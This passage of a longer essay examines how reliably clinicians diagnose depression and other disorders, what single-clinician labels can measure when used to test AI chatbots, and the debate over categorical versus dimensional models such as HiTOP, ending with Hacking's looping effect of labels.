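| 0.20 to 0.39 | Questionable | Poor |
| Below 0.20 | Unacceptable | Poor |

By the trials' labels, agreement was good or very good for 14 of the 23 diagnoses. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, said in Psychiatric News (2012) that this showed clinicians were comfortable with the new criteria. By Frances's labels, agreement was fair for five diagnoses and poor for 18. But after the results came out, Frances used a different scale, conceding in *DSM-5 Field Trials Discredit the American Psychiatric Association* (2012) that the top five would have counted as "good" in the past.

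Helena Kraemer, the statistician who designed the trials, had argued before the results appeared that psychiatrists should not be expected to agree more often than other doctors do. Few studies have had two doctors examine the same patient separately, but she and her colleagues found some. For diagnosing anaemia by looking at the inner eyelid, kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60. For skin infections it was about 0.4, and for various findings of a pelvic examination it was between 0.07 and 0.26. She concluded that a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal for a psychiatric diagnosis and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable.

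Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, objected that the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves called their result poor. A poor result elsewhere in medicine doesn't justify accepting one in psychiatry. His own field trial in the late 1970s also used separate interviews in ordinary clinics, and its overall kappa was 0.66.

Kraemer replied that the older figure was unreliable. In the DSM-III trial, clinicians chose which patients to assess, and nobody checked that they reached their diagnoses independently. Many samples were tiny, and all four perfect kappas came from three or fewer cases. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases. One of these, major affective disorders, had a kappa of 0.65. But that group combined depression with bipolar disorder, and it is easier to agree that someone has a serious mood disorder than to agree on which one.

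Kraemer has the stronger argument about method, since a trial in which clinicians select their own patients will probably make them look more consistent than they are. But her defence of low kappas doesn't apply to depression. She explained that values between 0.2 and 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a few random errors can obscure a weak signal. Depression was not rare in the trials, where clinicians diagnosed it in 19% to 37% of adult patients, depending on the site.

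At a kappa of 0.28, one clinician's diagnosis more than doubles the chance that another will make it, so Frances's claim that a diagnosis on which clinicians can't agree is "essentially worthless" goes too far here. This level of agreement may be enough for deciding whom to see again next week, but it is a poor basis for telling someone that they have a disorder or for marking a model's answer wrong when it differs from a clinician's diagnosis.

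### Why other studies report higher agreement

According to Frances, earlier studies of depression found about twice as much agreement as the DSM-5 trials, using essentially the same criteria. He blames the difference on incompetence in running the trials, but their design is a likelier explanation. Most studies of diagnostic agreement standardise the questions, have two people judge the same interview, or choose patients who are easy to classify, and the DSM-5 trials did none of these.

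A structured interview fixes the questions and the rules for combining the answers. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of one such interview in Germany. Trained interviewers, mostly young psychologists and students, read the questions from a computer, which worked out the diagnoses. Sixty volunteers aged 15 to 67 took the interview twice, about nine days apart, with a different interviewer each time. The kappas were 0.77 for major depression, 0.71 for generalised anxiety and 0.90 for PTSD, although only five people met the criteria for PTSD at both interviews.

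These were separate interviews, as in the DSM-5 trials, so a fixed set of questions can evidently produce good agreement even when a patient tells their story twice. But the fixed questions probably don't explain the whole difference. Many of the volunteers were university students, and 17 of the 60 had no disorder at either interview. It is easy to agree about people who are clearly well. The interview also asked about disorders at any time in a person's life, whereas the DSM-5 trials dealt with patients who currently had symptoms. Few clinics could use this interview with every patient, because it averaged two hours, including some extra questionnaires.

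The German results show how prevalence can mislead. The two interviews agreed on social anxiety disorder for 80% of people and on whether someone had any anxiety disorder for 78%. Yet kappa was only 0.29 for social anxiety and 0.55 for any anxiety disorder. Few people had social anxiety disorder, so most of the agreement about it was agreement that someone didn't have it. (The original abstract gave its kappa as 0.30. A correction that Hoyer and colleagues published a month later changed this to 0.29 and raised the kappa for having any disorder at all from 0.81 to 0.85.)

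Most of the disagreements about social anxiety were also small. Of the 12 people whose diagnosis changed between interviews, nine gave answers that differed on only one criterion, often how long the anxiety had lasted or whether they avoided social situations. When a diagnosis requires every item on a long list, a slightly different answer to one question can change the diagnosis.

Other studies have two people judge the same interview, which removes much more of the disagreement. Someone listening to a recording hears the same answers as the interviewer and can't ask a different question. If the interviewer decided early that the patient wasn't depressed and moved on, the listener has little evidence to suggest otherwise.

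*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reports a study that measured agreement using both recordings and fresh interviews. For a disorder of sexual interest and arousal, kappa was 0.89 between diagnoses from the original interview and its recording. With a fresh interview, kappa fell to 0.69 and raw agreement fell from 95% to 85%. Michael Chmielewski and colleagues made the same comparison among psychiatric patients in 2015 and also found much lower agreement when different clinicians held separate interviews. They argued that this disagreement had gone unnoticed for years because studies relied on recordings.

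Separate interviews don't always lower agreement by much. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarises research on the SCID-5, a structured interview based on the DSM, in which agreement was only slightly lower for separate interviews than for joint ones. Kappa for major depression was still at least 0.75. Standard questions may therefore improve agreement on depression more than sharing an interview does.

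The World Health Organization tested the reliability of ICD-11 by having two clinicians attend the same interview, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. Higher kappas from those trials would not show that ICD-11 has clearer criteria than DSM-5, because a comparison would have to test both manuals with the same kind of patients and interviews.

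Researchers know much less about how far clinicians agree in everyday diagnosis. Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry*, point out that researchers have seldom tested agreement without structured interviews since the 1970s. Most diagnoses in medical records come from unstructured interviews, as do many that people mention on Reddit. Datasets built from these diagnoses contain errors at a rate that nobody has measured.

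Tests of AI usually resemble the studies that use recordings. Every model receives the same transcript or case description, so the test leaves out any differences in how a person retells the story. A chatbot's users are more like patients in the DSM-5 trials. The person who wrote the break-up message on a Sunday night might write on Wednesday that work has been hectic and sleep is still bad, and not mention feeling empty. A model could reach the same conclusion from the first message every time and still reach a different one from the second.

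### What one clinician's label can measure

Suppose that there is a correct answer about whether each patient has depression and that a model always gets it right. How well would the model score if a researcher tested it against a single clinician's diagnoses?

We can roughly estimate how well a perfect model would agree with a clinician from the kappa between two clinicians, if we assume that clinicians make independent errors and miss as many cases as they wrongly add. The kappa between the model and one clinician is then the square root of the kappa between two clinicians. For depression, that is √0.28, or about 0.53. If 30% of patients were depressed, the model and the clinician would agree on about 80% of all patients.

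Of 1,000 patients, 300 would be depressed. The clinician would correctly diagnose 201 of them, miss 99 and wrongly diagnose 99 other patients. The researcher would then count 198 errors against the model, although it had made none. If the researcher used PTSD diagnoses instead, with a kappa of 0.67 and 44% of patients having PTSD, the perfect model would score about 91%. It would look worse at recognising depression than PTSD only because clinicians are less consistent in diagnosing depression.

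A score well above 80% in the depression test wouldn't necessarily mean that a model diagnoses depression accurately. If one clinician had labelled all the patients, a model could reach such a score by learning that clinician's habits, including the mistaken ones. A second clinician tested in the same way would score only 70%, the same as a program that answered "not depressed" every time.

Disagreement between clinicians limits how well a model can be tested more than it limits how accurate the model can be. In the example, clinicians diagnose depression in 67% of the people who have it and 14% of those who don't. A model trained on thousands of diagnoses from many clinicians could learn which ways of describing oneself usually lead to a diagnosis. If it then predicted depression only for people who are usually diagnosed, it could be right more often than any of the clinicians it learned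 from, because their random errors would largely cancel out.

A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses will learn the errors that most of them share. If most clinicians overlook depression in older men who complain only of back pain, the training data will contain that mistake thousands of times. A test using the same kind of labels would then mark the mistake as correct. Shared errors also raise agreement between clinicians, so kappa can be high even when clinicians make them.

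Researchers can get more reliable diagnoses to test AI against by asking more clinicians about each patient. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard estimate of how averaging affects reliability, five independent opinions on depression would have a combined reliability of about 0.66, compared with 0.28 for one. But each patient would have to sit through five interviews. Some tests of language models, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, have used structured interviews, which are an easier way to get more consistent labels.

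All these figures describe psychiatric patients. If the same clinicians assessed a group of chatbot users of whom 10% were depressed, and their error rates stayed the same, kappa would drop from 0.28 to about 0.16, and a colleague would confirm only a third of each clinician's depression diagnoses. The error rates might change too. Clarke and colleagues warn that agreement may be different for people whose symptoms are milder than those of patients at large academic clinics.

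### Agreement does not establish validity

Regier and colleagues use fever as an example of a sign that people can judge reliably but that doesn't pick out a single disease. Two clinicians with thermometers will agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but those patients might have flu, malaria or an infected tooth, which need different treatments.

The manuals' criteria could have the same weakness. According to the opening essay in Nemeroff and colleagues, the DSM-III approach was never intended to establish that the disorders were valid. Researchers test validity with other evidence, such as whether people with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment or have relatives with the disorder. Low agreement limits what this research can find, because if half the clinicians would have chosen a different group of patients, the group being studied is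 unlikely to share a cause or an effective treatment.

Some changes to diagnostic criteria would increase agreement between clinicians but make the diagnosis worse. Clinicians may disagree about whether a patient's symptoms cause "significant" distress or impairment, because that requires judgement. Removing this requirement could improve agreement, but people who are coping well would then also qualify for the diagnosis. Training a model purely to match diagnoses could cause the same problem, because detecting obvious symptoms would improve its score more than assessing circumstances that are hard to judge.

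### Do clinicians agree on what a good reply is?

A developer can avoid diagnosis by asking clinicians to judge a chatbot's replies instead of its users. OpenAI did this for its October 2025 update to GPT-5, when psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed on which replies were desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability.

OpenAI has not published a kappa or the share of replies that the clinicians considered desirable, and without that share nobody can work out the kappa. For agreement of 74%, the middle of the range, the possibilities differ widely:

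| Replies judged desirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 74% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

If the clinicians liked half the replies, they agreed moderately well, but if they liked or disliked 80% of them, they agreed less well than the clinicians in the DSM-5 trials did about depression. OpenAI chose difficult conversations and included replies from older models, so the share they liked may have been nearer to half than to 85%. On one widely used scale, "fair" agreement means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40. With 74% agreement, a kappa in that range would require the more common verdict, good or bad, to make up between 68% and 79% of the clinicians' ratings. But OpenAI doesn't say which scale it had in mind.

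The clinicians also had an easier task than those in the DSM-5 trials, because they all read the same text, whereas a patient in the trials could tell one clinician something and forget to tell another. Their disagreements must have come from how they read the conversation or from what they think a good reply is. So judging replies instead of people does not by itself make labels consistent.

A low kappa doesn't mean OpenAI's comparison between models is wrong. Random disagreement adds errors to both models' scores, which usually makes a real difference between them look smaller. The finding that GPT-5 produced 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o could therefore still hold, provided the clinicians didn't favour one model for an irrelevant reason, such as its style. A low kappa is a bigger problem for judgments of single replies. If a developer trains a model on one clinician's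 opinion, a different clinician might have taught it the opposite.

Replies are easier to assess repeatedly than patients, because five clinicians can read the same transcript without anyone having to repeat a painful story. Averaging five opinions would raise the reliability to about 0.82 if the kappa for one opinion is 0.48, but to only about 0.54 if it is 0.19. Averaging also works best when the disagreements are random. Suppose half the clinicians think every reply to the break-up message should mention a doctor, and the other half think this would be a cold way to answer someone who has just lost a partner. More opinions would measure that split more precisely, but the developer would still have to choose which view to follow.

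## Are mental disorders categories or matters of degree?

Two clinicians can agree that a patient is fairly low and still disagree about whether to diagnose depression. This may explain some of the poor agreement in the DSM-5 field trials, because clinicians using the manual must decide yes or no, and many patients are close to the threshold. If depression varies by degree, as blood pressure does, the threshold is a convention, and a chatbot that tried to work out which side of it a user was on would be applying that convention rather than detecting a natural boundary.

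### What a cut-off does to a score

The PHQ-9 scores each of nine symptoms from 0 to 3 by how often it occurs, so totals run from 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off for depression is 10. A person who scores 9 and a person who scores 10 may differ only in that the first slept badly on several days and the second on more than half the days. The cut-off separates these two but groups the second with someone who scores 27 and has every symptom nearly every day.

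Cut-offs also make measurements less repeatable. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* describes a study in which parents rated the nine symptoms in 288 children, and again one to two weeks later. The totals were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.83. If the scores followed a bell curve and researchers replaced them with two labels, "high" for the top half of the children and "low" for the rest, the same answers would give a kappa of only about 0.62 between the two occasions. If just the top tenth counted as "high", kappa would be about 0.55, and four in ten of the children labelled "high" the first time would lose that label the second time. The DSM makes this kind of cut twice, first when a clinician decides whether each symptom is present and again when they check whether there are at least five.

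Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011), in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, combined results from 58 studies with 59,575 participants. Continuous measures were 15% more reliable than yes-or-no measures and 37% more valid, meaning that they correlated more strongly with the things they should correlate with. The gains appeared across types of sample and disorder, with few exceptions. Greater validity would let researchers use much smaller studies. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 by the usual statistical standards takes about 194 people, while detecting one 37% larger takes about 102.

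Most of the gain in validity from continuous measures may come from avoiding the information loss caused by a cut-off. Splitting a bell curve of scores so that a quarter of people fall above the cut-off weakens its correlation with any other measure by about 27%, so restoring the full scores raises the correlation by about 36%. The same would happen in a study of basketball that recorded players only as "tall" or "not tall". The finding is therefore a good reason to keep the full scores, but indirect evidence about whether disorders are matters of degree. If most disorders had sharp boundaries, a well-placed cut-off would discard mostly noise, and continuous measures would presumably have improved validity less.

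### Looking for a natural boundary

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to test directly whether a condition has a natural boundary. One of these methods ranks people by one symptom, such as low mood. The researcher makes a cut near the bottom of the ranking, compares the average score for a second symptom, such as poor sleep, above and below the cut, and then repeats the comparison at higher and higher cuts. If the sample contains two distinct groups, the difference is greatest where the cut falls between them, and a graph of the differences has a hump. If people vary smoothly, the difference is greatest when the cut isolates a few people at either end, and the graph looks more like a dish.

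Researchers used to judge these graphs by eye. Since 2007 most have compared them with graphs from two sets of simulated data, one with a built-in boundary and one without. The comparison gives an index from 0 to 1. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, values above 0.55 favour a category, and values in between are ambiguous. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the average index from several methods was correct 99.4% of the time.

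*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gathered 317 findings that used this index. About 240 of them (75.7%) favoured a dimension, 53 (16.7%) favoured a category and 24 (7.6%) were ambiguous. The evidence strongly favoured dimensions for mood, anxiety and personality disorders. It did not clearly favour categories for any group of conditions, though the results for eating disorders, substance use and childhood disorders were close to the middle of the index. Mental disorders as a whole were not significantly more category-like than ordinary differences such as personality traits.

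By contrast, 57.8% of 185 findings from older studies that did not use the index favoured a category. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of these categories were spurious, because the difference between findings with and without the index remained after they accounted for which conditions the studies had examined.

Haslam and colleagues also list six possible exceptions, for which several independent findings pointed to a category: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of aggression), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Whether a condition is on this list has little to do with how well clinicians agree on who has it. In the field trials, clinicians agreed much better on PTSD, which Haslam and colleagues group with the dimensional anxiety disorders, than on alcohol use disorder. The traumatic event makes PTSD easier to agree on,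 even if the symptoms shade gradually into ordinary fear.

Autism has had the closest scrutiny since then. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders. ADHD and language impairment looked dimensional. All four studies that tested whether autism as a whole has a boundary found at least some evidence of one, but all four mixed, or probably mixed, people from different sources, such as autistic patients from clinics and volunteers without a diagnosis. This leaves out many of the people in between, and the gap can look like a natural boundary. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a continuous trait and sampled it in this way, the taxometric methods consistently found a false category.

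Mixed sampling may not be the whole explanation, because one of the studies examined autism and ADHD in the same mixed sample and found that only autism looked mostly categorical. Toffalini and colleagues consider the question open. They note that a small share of autistic people carry rare genetic variants with large effects, which could create a real boundary for some cases.

For depression, there is firmer evidence against a natural boundary. Depression can still be real and severe, just as high blood pressure can be fatal even though it has no natural boundary either.

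### Building scales from symptoms that occur together

The most developed alternative to diagnostic categories is HiTOP, which Kotov, Krueger and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*. Hyman, who called the DSM an "epistemic prison", and Darrel Regier, who reported the DSM-5 field trials, were among the co-authors.

HiTOP rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden scales, or factors, behind a large number of correlations. Suppose that researchers ask thousands of people about emptiness, guilt and fatigue, and find these correlations:

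- emptiness and guilt: 0.56
- emptiness and fatigue: 0.48
- guilt and fatigue: 0.42

The simplest explanation is a single factor that influences all three symptoms. Each symptom then has a "loading", which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two symptoms is the product of their loadings. The square of the loading for emptiness is therefore (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which makes the loading 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for guilt and 0.6 for fatigue. These loadings reproduce all three correlations exactly (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42).

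Real studies have many more symptoms and never fit this neatly, so researchers look for the set of factors that comes closest. The factors are usually correlated too. People who score high on a depression factor tend to score high on an anxiety factor, for example, and a second round of analysis can look for a broader factor behind both. Repeating this produces a hierarchy. The last column below follows one symptom from the break-up message up through HiTOP's levels:

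| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and traits | More than 100 narrow scales | Insomnia |
| Syndromes | Symptoms that tend to occur together | Vegetative (bodily) depression |
| Subfactors | Closely related syndromes | Distress |
| Spectra | Six broad groups | Internalising |
| Superspectra | Pairs of spectra | Emotional dysfunction |
| General factor | What all mental ill-health has in common | p |

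"Distress" is narrower in HiTOP than in ordinary use because it excludes fear, which has its own subfactor. The internalising spectrum covers problems that people mostly suffer inwardly, such as sadness and worry. *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* sets out how the six spectra pair up. The internalising and somatoform (bodily complaints) spectra come under emotional dysfunction. Thought disorder and detachment come under psychosis, and disinhibited and antagonistic behaviour come under externalising.

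HiTOP gives a person a profile of scores instead of a diagnosis. This avoids the field-trial disagreements over how many disorders to diagnose. A patient with symptoms of both depression and anxiety has a high internalising score, and narrower scores show which problems are worst.

In *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, a more recent study, Forbes, Baillie and colleagues tested whether a similar hierarchy would emerge without starting from the DSM's disorders. They broke DSM-5 down into its individual symptoms and used answers from 14,762 people about which ones they had experienced. They held back 3,000 of these people's answers to check the groupings found in the rest. The upper levels of the resulting hierarchy closely resembled HiTOP. Some DSM disorders remained intact as groups of symptoms, but others were mixtures. Because people reported their own symptoms, the hierarchy describes how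 people answer questions about themselves, which may differ from what a clinician would observe.

### Can a factor be reified too?

Saying that a person feels empty because they score high on internalising is as circular as saying they feel empty because they have depression, since feeling empty counts towards the score. HiTOP's supporters have written that it can "carve nature at its joints", a claim that Haeffel et al. (2022) single out in their critique.

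The general factor, p, is the easiest to misread in this way. If every symptom is at least slightly correlated with every other, factor analysis will produce a general factor, whatever the reason for the correlations. People with one problem might be more likely to develop others because of shared genes or a hard childhood, or some people might give high answers to every question on a form. Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro (2023), in *Defining the p-factor*, list five theories of what p is: a tendency to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thinking, low cognitive functioning, or the impairment that any disorder causes. These would call for very different treatments.

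Defenders of p have answered some of these criticisms. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023), in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, argue that researchers have confused one statistical model of p with the idea that all disorders have something in common. In data from a long-running study of British twins, p behaved much the same whichever model they used. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* defends p against charges that it fails to replicate and that it reflects the habits of whoever fills in the form. However, a factor can be stable and predict things well even if no one knows what it is.

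Network theory explains the same correlations without a hidden factor, by proposing that symptoms cause one another. A person who sleeps badly might cancel plans the next day because they are tired, feel lonelier, and then lie awake thinking about it. Emptiness, guilt and fatigue would be correlated in such a network just as they would be if one underlying condition caused all three, so the correlations alone can't show which account is right.

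The theory also allows for something between a category and a dimension. When symptoms reinforce one another strongly enough, a small push might tip a person from coping fairly well into a depression that sustains itself. That person would have crossed a real threshold, but the threshold might differ from one person to the next. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to detect such tipping points in advance. In one patient, low moods began to fluctuate more and last longer before a relapse. Larger studies have cast doubt on the reliability of these warning signs. Most network studies have also measured people only once, which gives little information about which symptom came first.

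### Brain systems and the severity of personality disorder

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) is a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that starts from psychological functions instead of symptoms. Researchers study functions such as the response to threat or reward, and the brain circuits that support them, across the full range from healthy to severely impaired. For example, a study might recruit people who have lost pleasure in things, whether their diagnosis is depression or schizophrenia, and examine how their brains respond to a reward. RDoC was meant to free researchers from the DSM and does not tell clinicians how to diagnose anyone. McGorry and colleagues cite critics who regard it as older biological psychiatry in a new form.

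Official diagnostic manuals have moved furthest towards dimensions with personality disorder. ICD-10 listed separate types, such as paranoid and dependent personality disorder. ICD-11 replaced them with a single diagnosis, which clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. They can also record prominent traits, such as detachment. ICD-11 kept one of the old types as an optional "borderline pattern". The change fits the taxometric evidence, which favours dimensions even more strongly for personality disorders than for other mental disorders. Clinicians must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether a person has a personality disorder at all.

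### Treatment decisions need thresholds

The American Psychiatric Association committee planning the next DSM argues for keeping categories because "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." For example, a doctor either starts a patient on an antidepressant or doesn't. Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist in Cleveland, quotes the committee in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA’s Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026).

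The committee is right that decisions need thresholds, but different decisions can use different ones. Doctors regard blood pressure as continuous and still use a cut-off of 140 for hypertension. McGorry and colleagues propose setting psychiatric thresholds similarly, based on what happens to people treated above and below them. One measure is the number needed to treat, which is how many people must be treated for one more to benefit. Suppose that 50% of people with PHQ-9 scores around 20 recover with a treatment and 30% recover without it. The number needed to treat would be five. If the rates were 75% and 70% for people with scores around 8, it would be 20. Twenty might be acceptable for a leaflet about sleep but not for a drug with unpleasant side effects, so the two should have different cut-offs.

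The DSM's thresholds mostly lack this kind of support. Aftab quotes Robert Spitzer as explaining that depression requires five symptoms because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." The threshold for prolonged grief disorder is a year after the death, reportedly set later than the research supported to avoid a public backlash. These were reasonable guesses, but insurers and clinics have since used them to decide who gets help. McGorry and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented teenager, Robin, who is anxious and withdrawn after being bullied. A psychologist tells Robin that the symptoms are too mild for any DSM disorder, so Robin can't get the available services, and over the next few years Robin drops out of school and rarely leaves the bedroom. The story doesn't show how often this happens, and McGorry and colleagues acknowledge that looser boundaries have led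 to overdiagnosis of ADHD, autism and common mental disorders, diverting resources from people who need them more.

A more serious objection is that nobody has yet shown that patients do much better when clinicians use dimensions. McGorry and colleagues report that HiTOP is more reliable than traditional diagnosis and predicts more, and that clinicians increasingly accept it. But better prediction is useful only if it leads to better treatment, and most treatment trials recruited patients by diagnosis. A clinician using an internalising score to choose a drug will probably have to translate the score back into "depression". McGorry and colleagues conclude that neither HiTOP, RDoC nor a third approach, clinical staging, is "yet fit for purpose", even though they include leading figures in all three.

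### The proposals for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association has moved some way towards dimensions. American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), published in January, introduces five papers by its planning committee and proposes dividing an assessment into four parts:

1. the person's circumstances, including money, culture, surroundings, daily functioning and quality of life
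2. biological measures, once any are good enough
3. diagnoses, which can be broad or specific and have a severity rating
4. symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

Diagnoses would stay, but the record would include more information about the patient. The committee's example is a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The record would include a severity rating for each diagnosis, along with the patient's low income, possible job loss, childhood abuse and anxiety common to all three conditions. A presentation on the American Psychiatric Association's *The Future DSM* lists among the benefits that diagnoses would be reified less, or treated less as things that exist in their own right.

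The plan has no firm timetable. According to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the manual would become an online "living document" that the association could update more easily. In January the committee suggested replacing "Statistical" in the title with "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) treated the new name as settled.

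Critics differ over what the plan lacks. Aftab thinks its idea of a dimension is too weak. A PHQ-9 total is a dimension in the sense that it is a number instead of a yes or no, but HiTOP also requires that the items on a scale belong together statistically and that the scale measure something different from its neighbours. Adding severity ratings to the existing disorders leaves the categories unchanged. Aftab would like the next manual to include HiTOP in an appendix and explain where each threshold came from. An article in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that it is too early to choose between categories and dimensions, because the committee has largely skipped the question of whether the diagnoses are valid.

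One of the proposed changes could make chatbots more likely to name a disorder. It would let a clinician with little information record a broad category such as "depression" without establishing the exact diagnosis. That is sensible in an emergency department, but a chatbot nearly always has little information, so the same rule could lead it to apply broad labels routinely on thin evidence.

### When language models rate severity

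If mental ill-health varies by degree, models might do better at rating its severity than at naming disorders. In their study of Polish life stories, Drożdż and colleagues asked both the clinicians and the models for a diagnosis and a severity rating, which allows a small comparison.

The clinicians agreed poorly on both diagnosis and severity, scoring 0.14 and 0.22 respectively on a statistic similar to kappa. The small advantage for severity may not be real. There were only seven cases, the clinicians could write down any diagnosis but had only four severity levels to choose from, and the severity figure counted near misses as partial agreement.

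Neither the clinicians nor the models were more accurate on severity than on diagnosis. The clinicians got 51% of diagnoses and 36% of severity ratings right. Random guessing among the four severity levels would get 25%. The best model on diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro, got 71% right, and the best on severity, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 67%. Drożdż and colleagues think the older diagnostic labels may still have more influence on models because they are so common in everyday speech and online text. But the scoring put severity at a disadvantage. A rating had to match exactly, so calling a severe problem moderate counted as just as wrong as calling the person healthy. Scoring this way treats the scale as four separate categories, which removes the main benefit of using a scale.

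Both the models and the clinicians were also more confident about severity than about diagnosis, although they were right about severity less often. On a scale from 1 to 4, the models' average confidence was 3.07 for severity and 2.94 for diagnosis, and the clinicians' was 2.86 and 2.52. A severity rating may feel safer because it commits the rater to less.

Lin's experiments with depression ratings give better evidence for using scores instead of labels, because two models that ranked people about equally well flagged very different numbers of them. Most of what the models had learned was in the ranking, which the cut-off hid. But one model's 12 may mean the same as another's 6, so a developer would still have to check each model's scores against real people before using them, and again whenever the prompt's wording changes.

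### The break-up message on a scale

The break-up message would probably score 6 on the PHQ-9, but it leaves seven questions unanswered, and those could raise the total to as much as 27. A chatbot that counted the unanswered questions as zero would conclude that the problem was mild. A chatbot using a scale would need to ask about the missing symptoms, just as it would if it used categories.

The questions would differ somewhat, however. A chatbot trying to settle a diagnosis would ask about the remaining symptoms until it had counted five or ruled them out. A chatbot that treated distress as a matter of degree would ask how bad the nights are, whether the person is managing at work, and above all whether things are getting better. Three weeks of symptoms counts towards a diagnosis under the DSM, but if the person has gone from two hours of sleep a night to five in that time, a scale would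 show mostly improvement.

A chatbot that treated disorders as matters of degree would also adjust its response to their severity. The models Benson and colleagues tested became much more likely to suggest professional help at the first mild symptom and only slightly more likely as symptoms got worse. A graded response might start with conversation and practical ideas about sleep, then raise the possibility of seeing a doctor if weeks passed without improvement. A symptom scale doesn't determine when to make that suggestion, so somebody has to decide by weighing the consequences of an unnecessary referral against those of a missed one. Thoughts of suicide would need a separate response, whatever the person's total score.

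A score would also leave out the break-up. The PHQ-9 and HiTOP both describe symptoms, so a person whose partner left gets the same scores as someone who feels just as bad for no apparent reason. Network theory can better account for the event, since a break-up can set off the chain of symptoms, and it suggests asking what keeps the person awake.

Using PHQ-9 totals instead of diagnostic labels to define a chatbot's target would still tie the target to the DSM, because the questionnaire follows the manual's list of depression symptoms. That list doesn't include whether the person has anyone to spend the weekend with.

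## Can a label from a chatbot change the person who receives it?

Hearing the word "depression" can affect a person, whether depression is a category or a matter of degree. Suppose a chatbot answers the break-up message with "this sounds like depression". The person might be relieved that there is a word for it and book an appointment with a doctor. But the label could also help to bring about what it describes. The person might start counting every bad night as a symptom, cancel their weekend plans because they assume depressed people can't enjoy anything, and feel worse by Monday.

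### Hacking's looping effect

Ian Hacking named this kind of feedback in a 1995 essay, "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds". In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) explains it by contrasting indifferent kinds with interactive ones. "Quark" is an indifferent kind because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. "Plutonium" is also indifferent, because although people make plutonium and it can kill them, it is not aware of its name. "Hyperactive child" is an interactive kind because parents, teachers and sometimes the children themselves know the classification and act on it. The children may change as a result, and experts may then have to revise what they believe about hyperactive children.

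A label can affect people who never hear it. Schools once taught hyperactive children in rooms with bare walls and curtained windows, where the teacher wore a plain black dress, so that nothing would excite them. Such a room could change how a child behaved even if nobody explained the reason for it. A chatbot that never names a disorder could also change how a user behaves. If a hidden classifier marks the user as at risk and the replies become more guarded, the label affects the user even though they have never seen it.

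Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. Experts introduce a concept and a name for it.
2. They classify certain people under it and treat them accordingly.
3. Some of those people come to identify with the classification, knowingly or not.
4. They change, often acquiring new characteristics.
5. The experts revise the concept, or their beliefs about it, to fit the changed people.

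The revised concept can then start the process again. People can also resist a classification. Someone called a child abuser, for example, may reject the label and change their behaviour so that it no longer applies.

Hacking's main case was multiple personality, which *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) recounts briefly. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, similar to some that doctors had described a century earlier and largely forgotten. A few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms their doctors expected. Then the symptoms became stranger. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and this became part of the standard description of the condition. Therapists tried to draw out more personalities. They also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients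 recovered memories of it. In 1983 Hacking said confidently that there would never be "split bars" for people with multiple personalities, as there were gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

Better detection of an existing condition could explain why psychiatrists found more patients, but it doesn't obviously explain why each patient had more personalities. Still, Hacking's evidence is historical, and several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the name contributed and how much came from the therapy or from television.

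Hacking thought that names affect people as part of a framework of five interacting elements: the classification, the people classified, institutions such as clinics and talk shows, knowledge, and the experts who produce it. The "knowledge" need not be true, because beliefs that later look like terrible mistakes affect people just as much as true ones. Experts can also disagree. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked to see her health insurance card, which had her name and photograph on it, and said that the person on the card was the only one he was treating. Hacking thought that such a patient would become a very different person with a sceptical doctor than with one who believed in the diagnosis.

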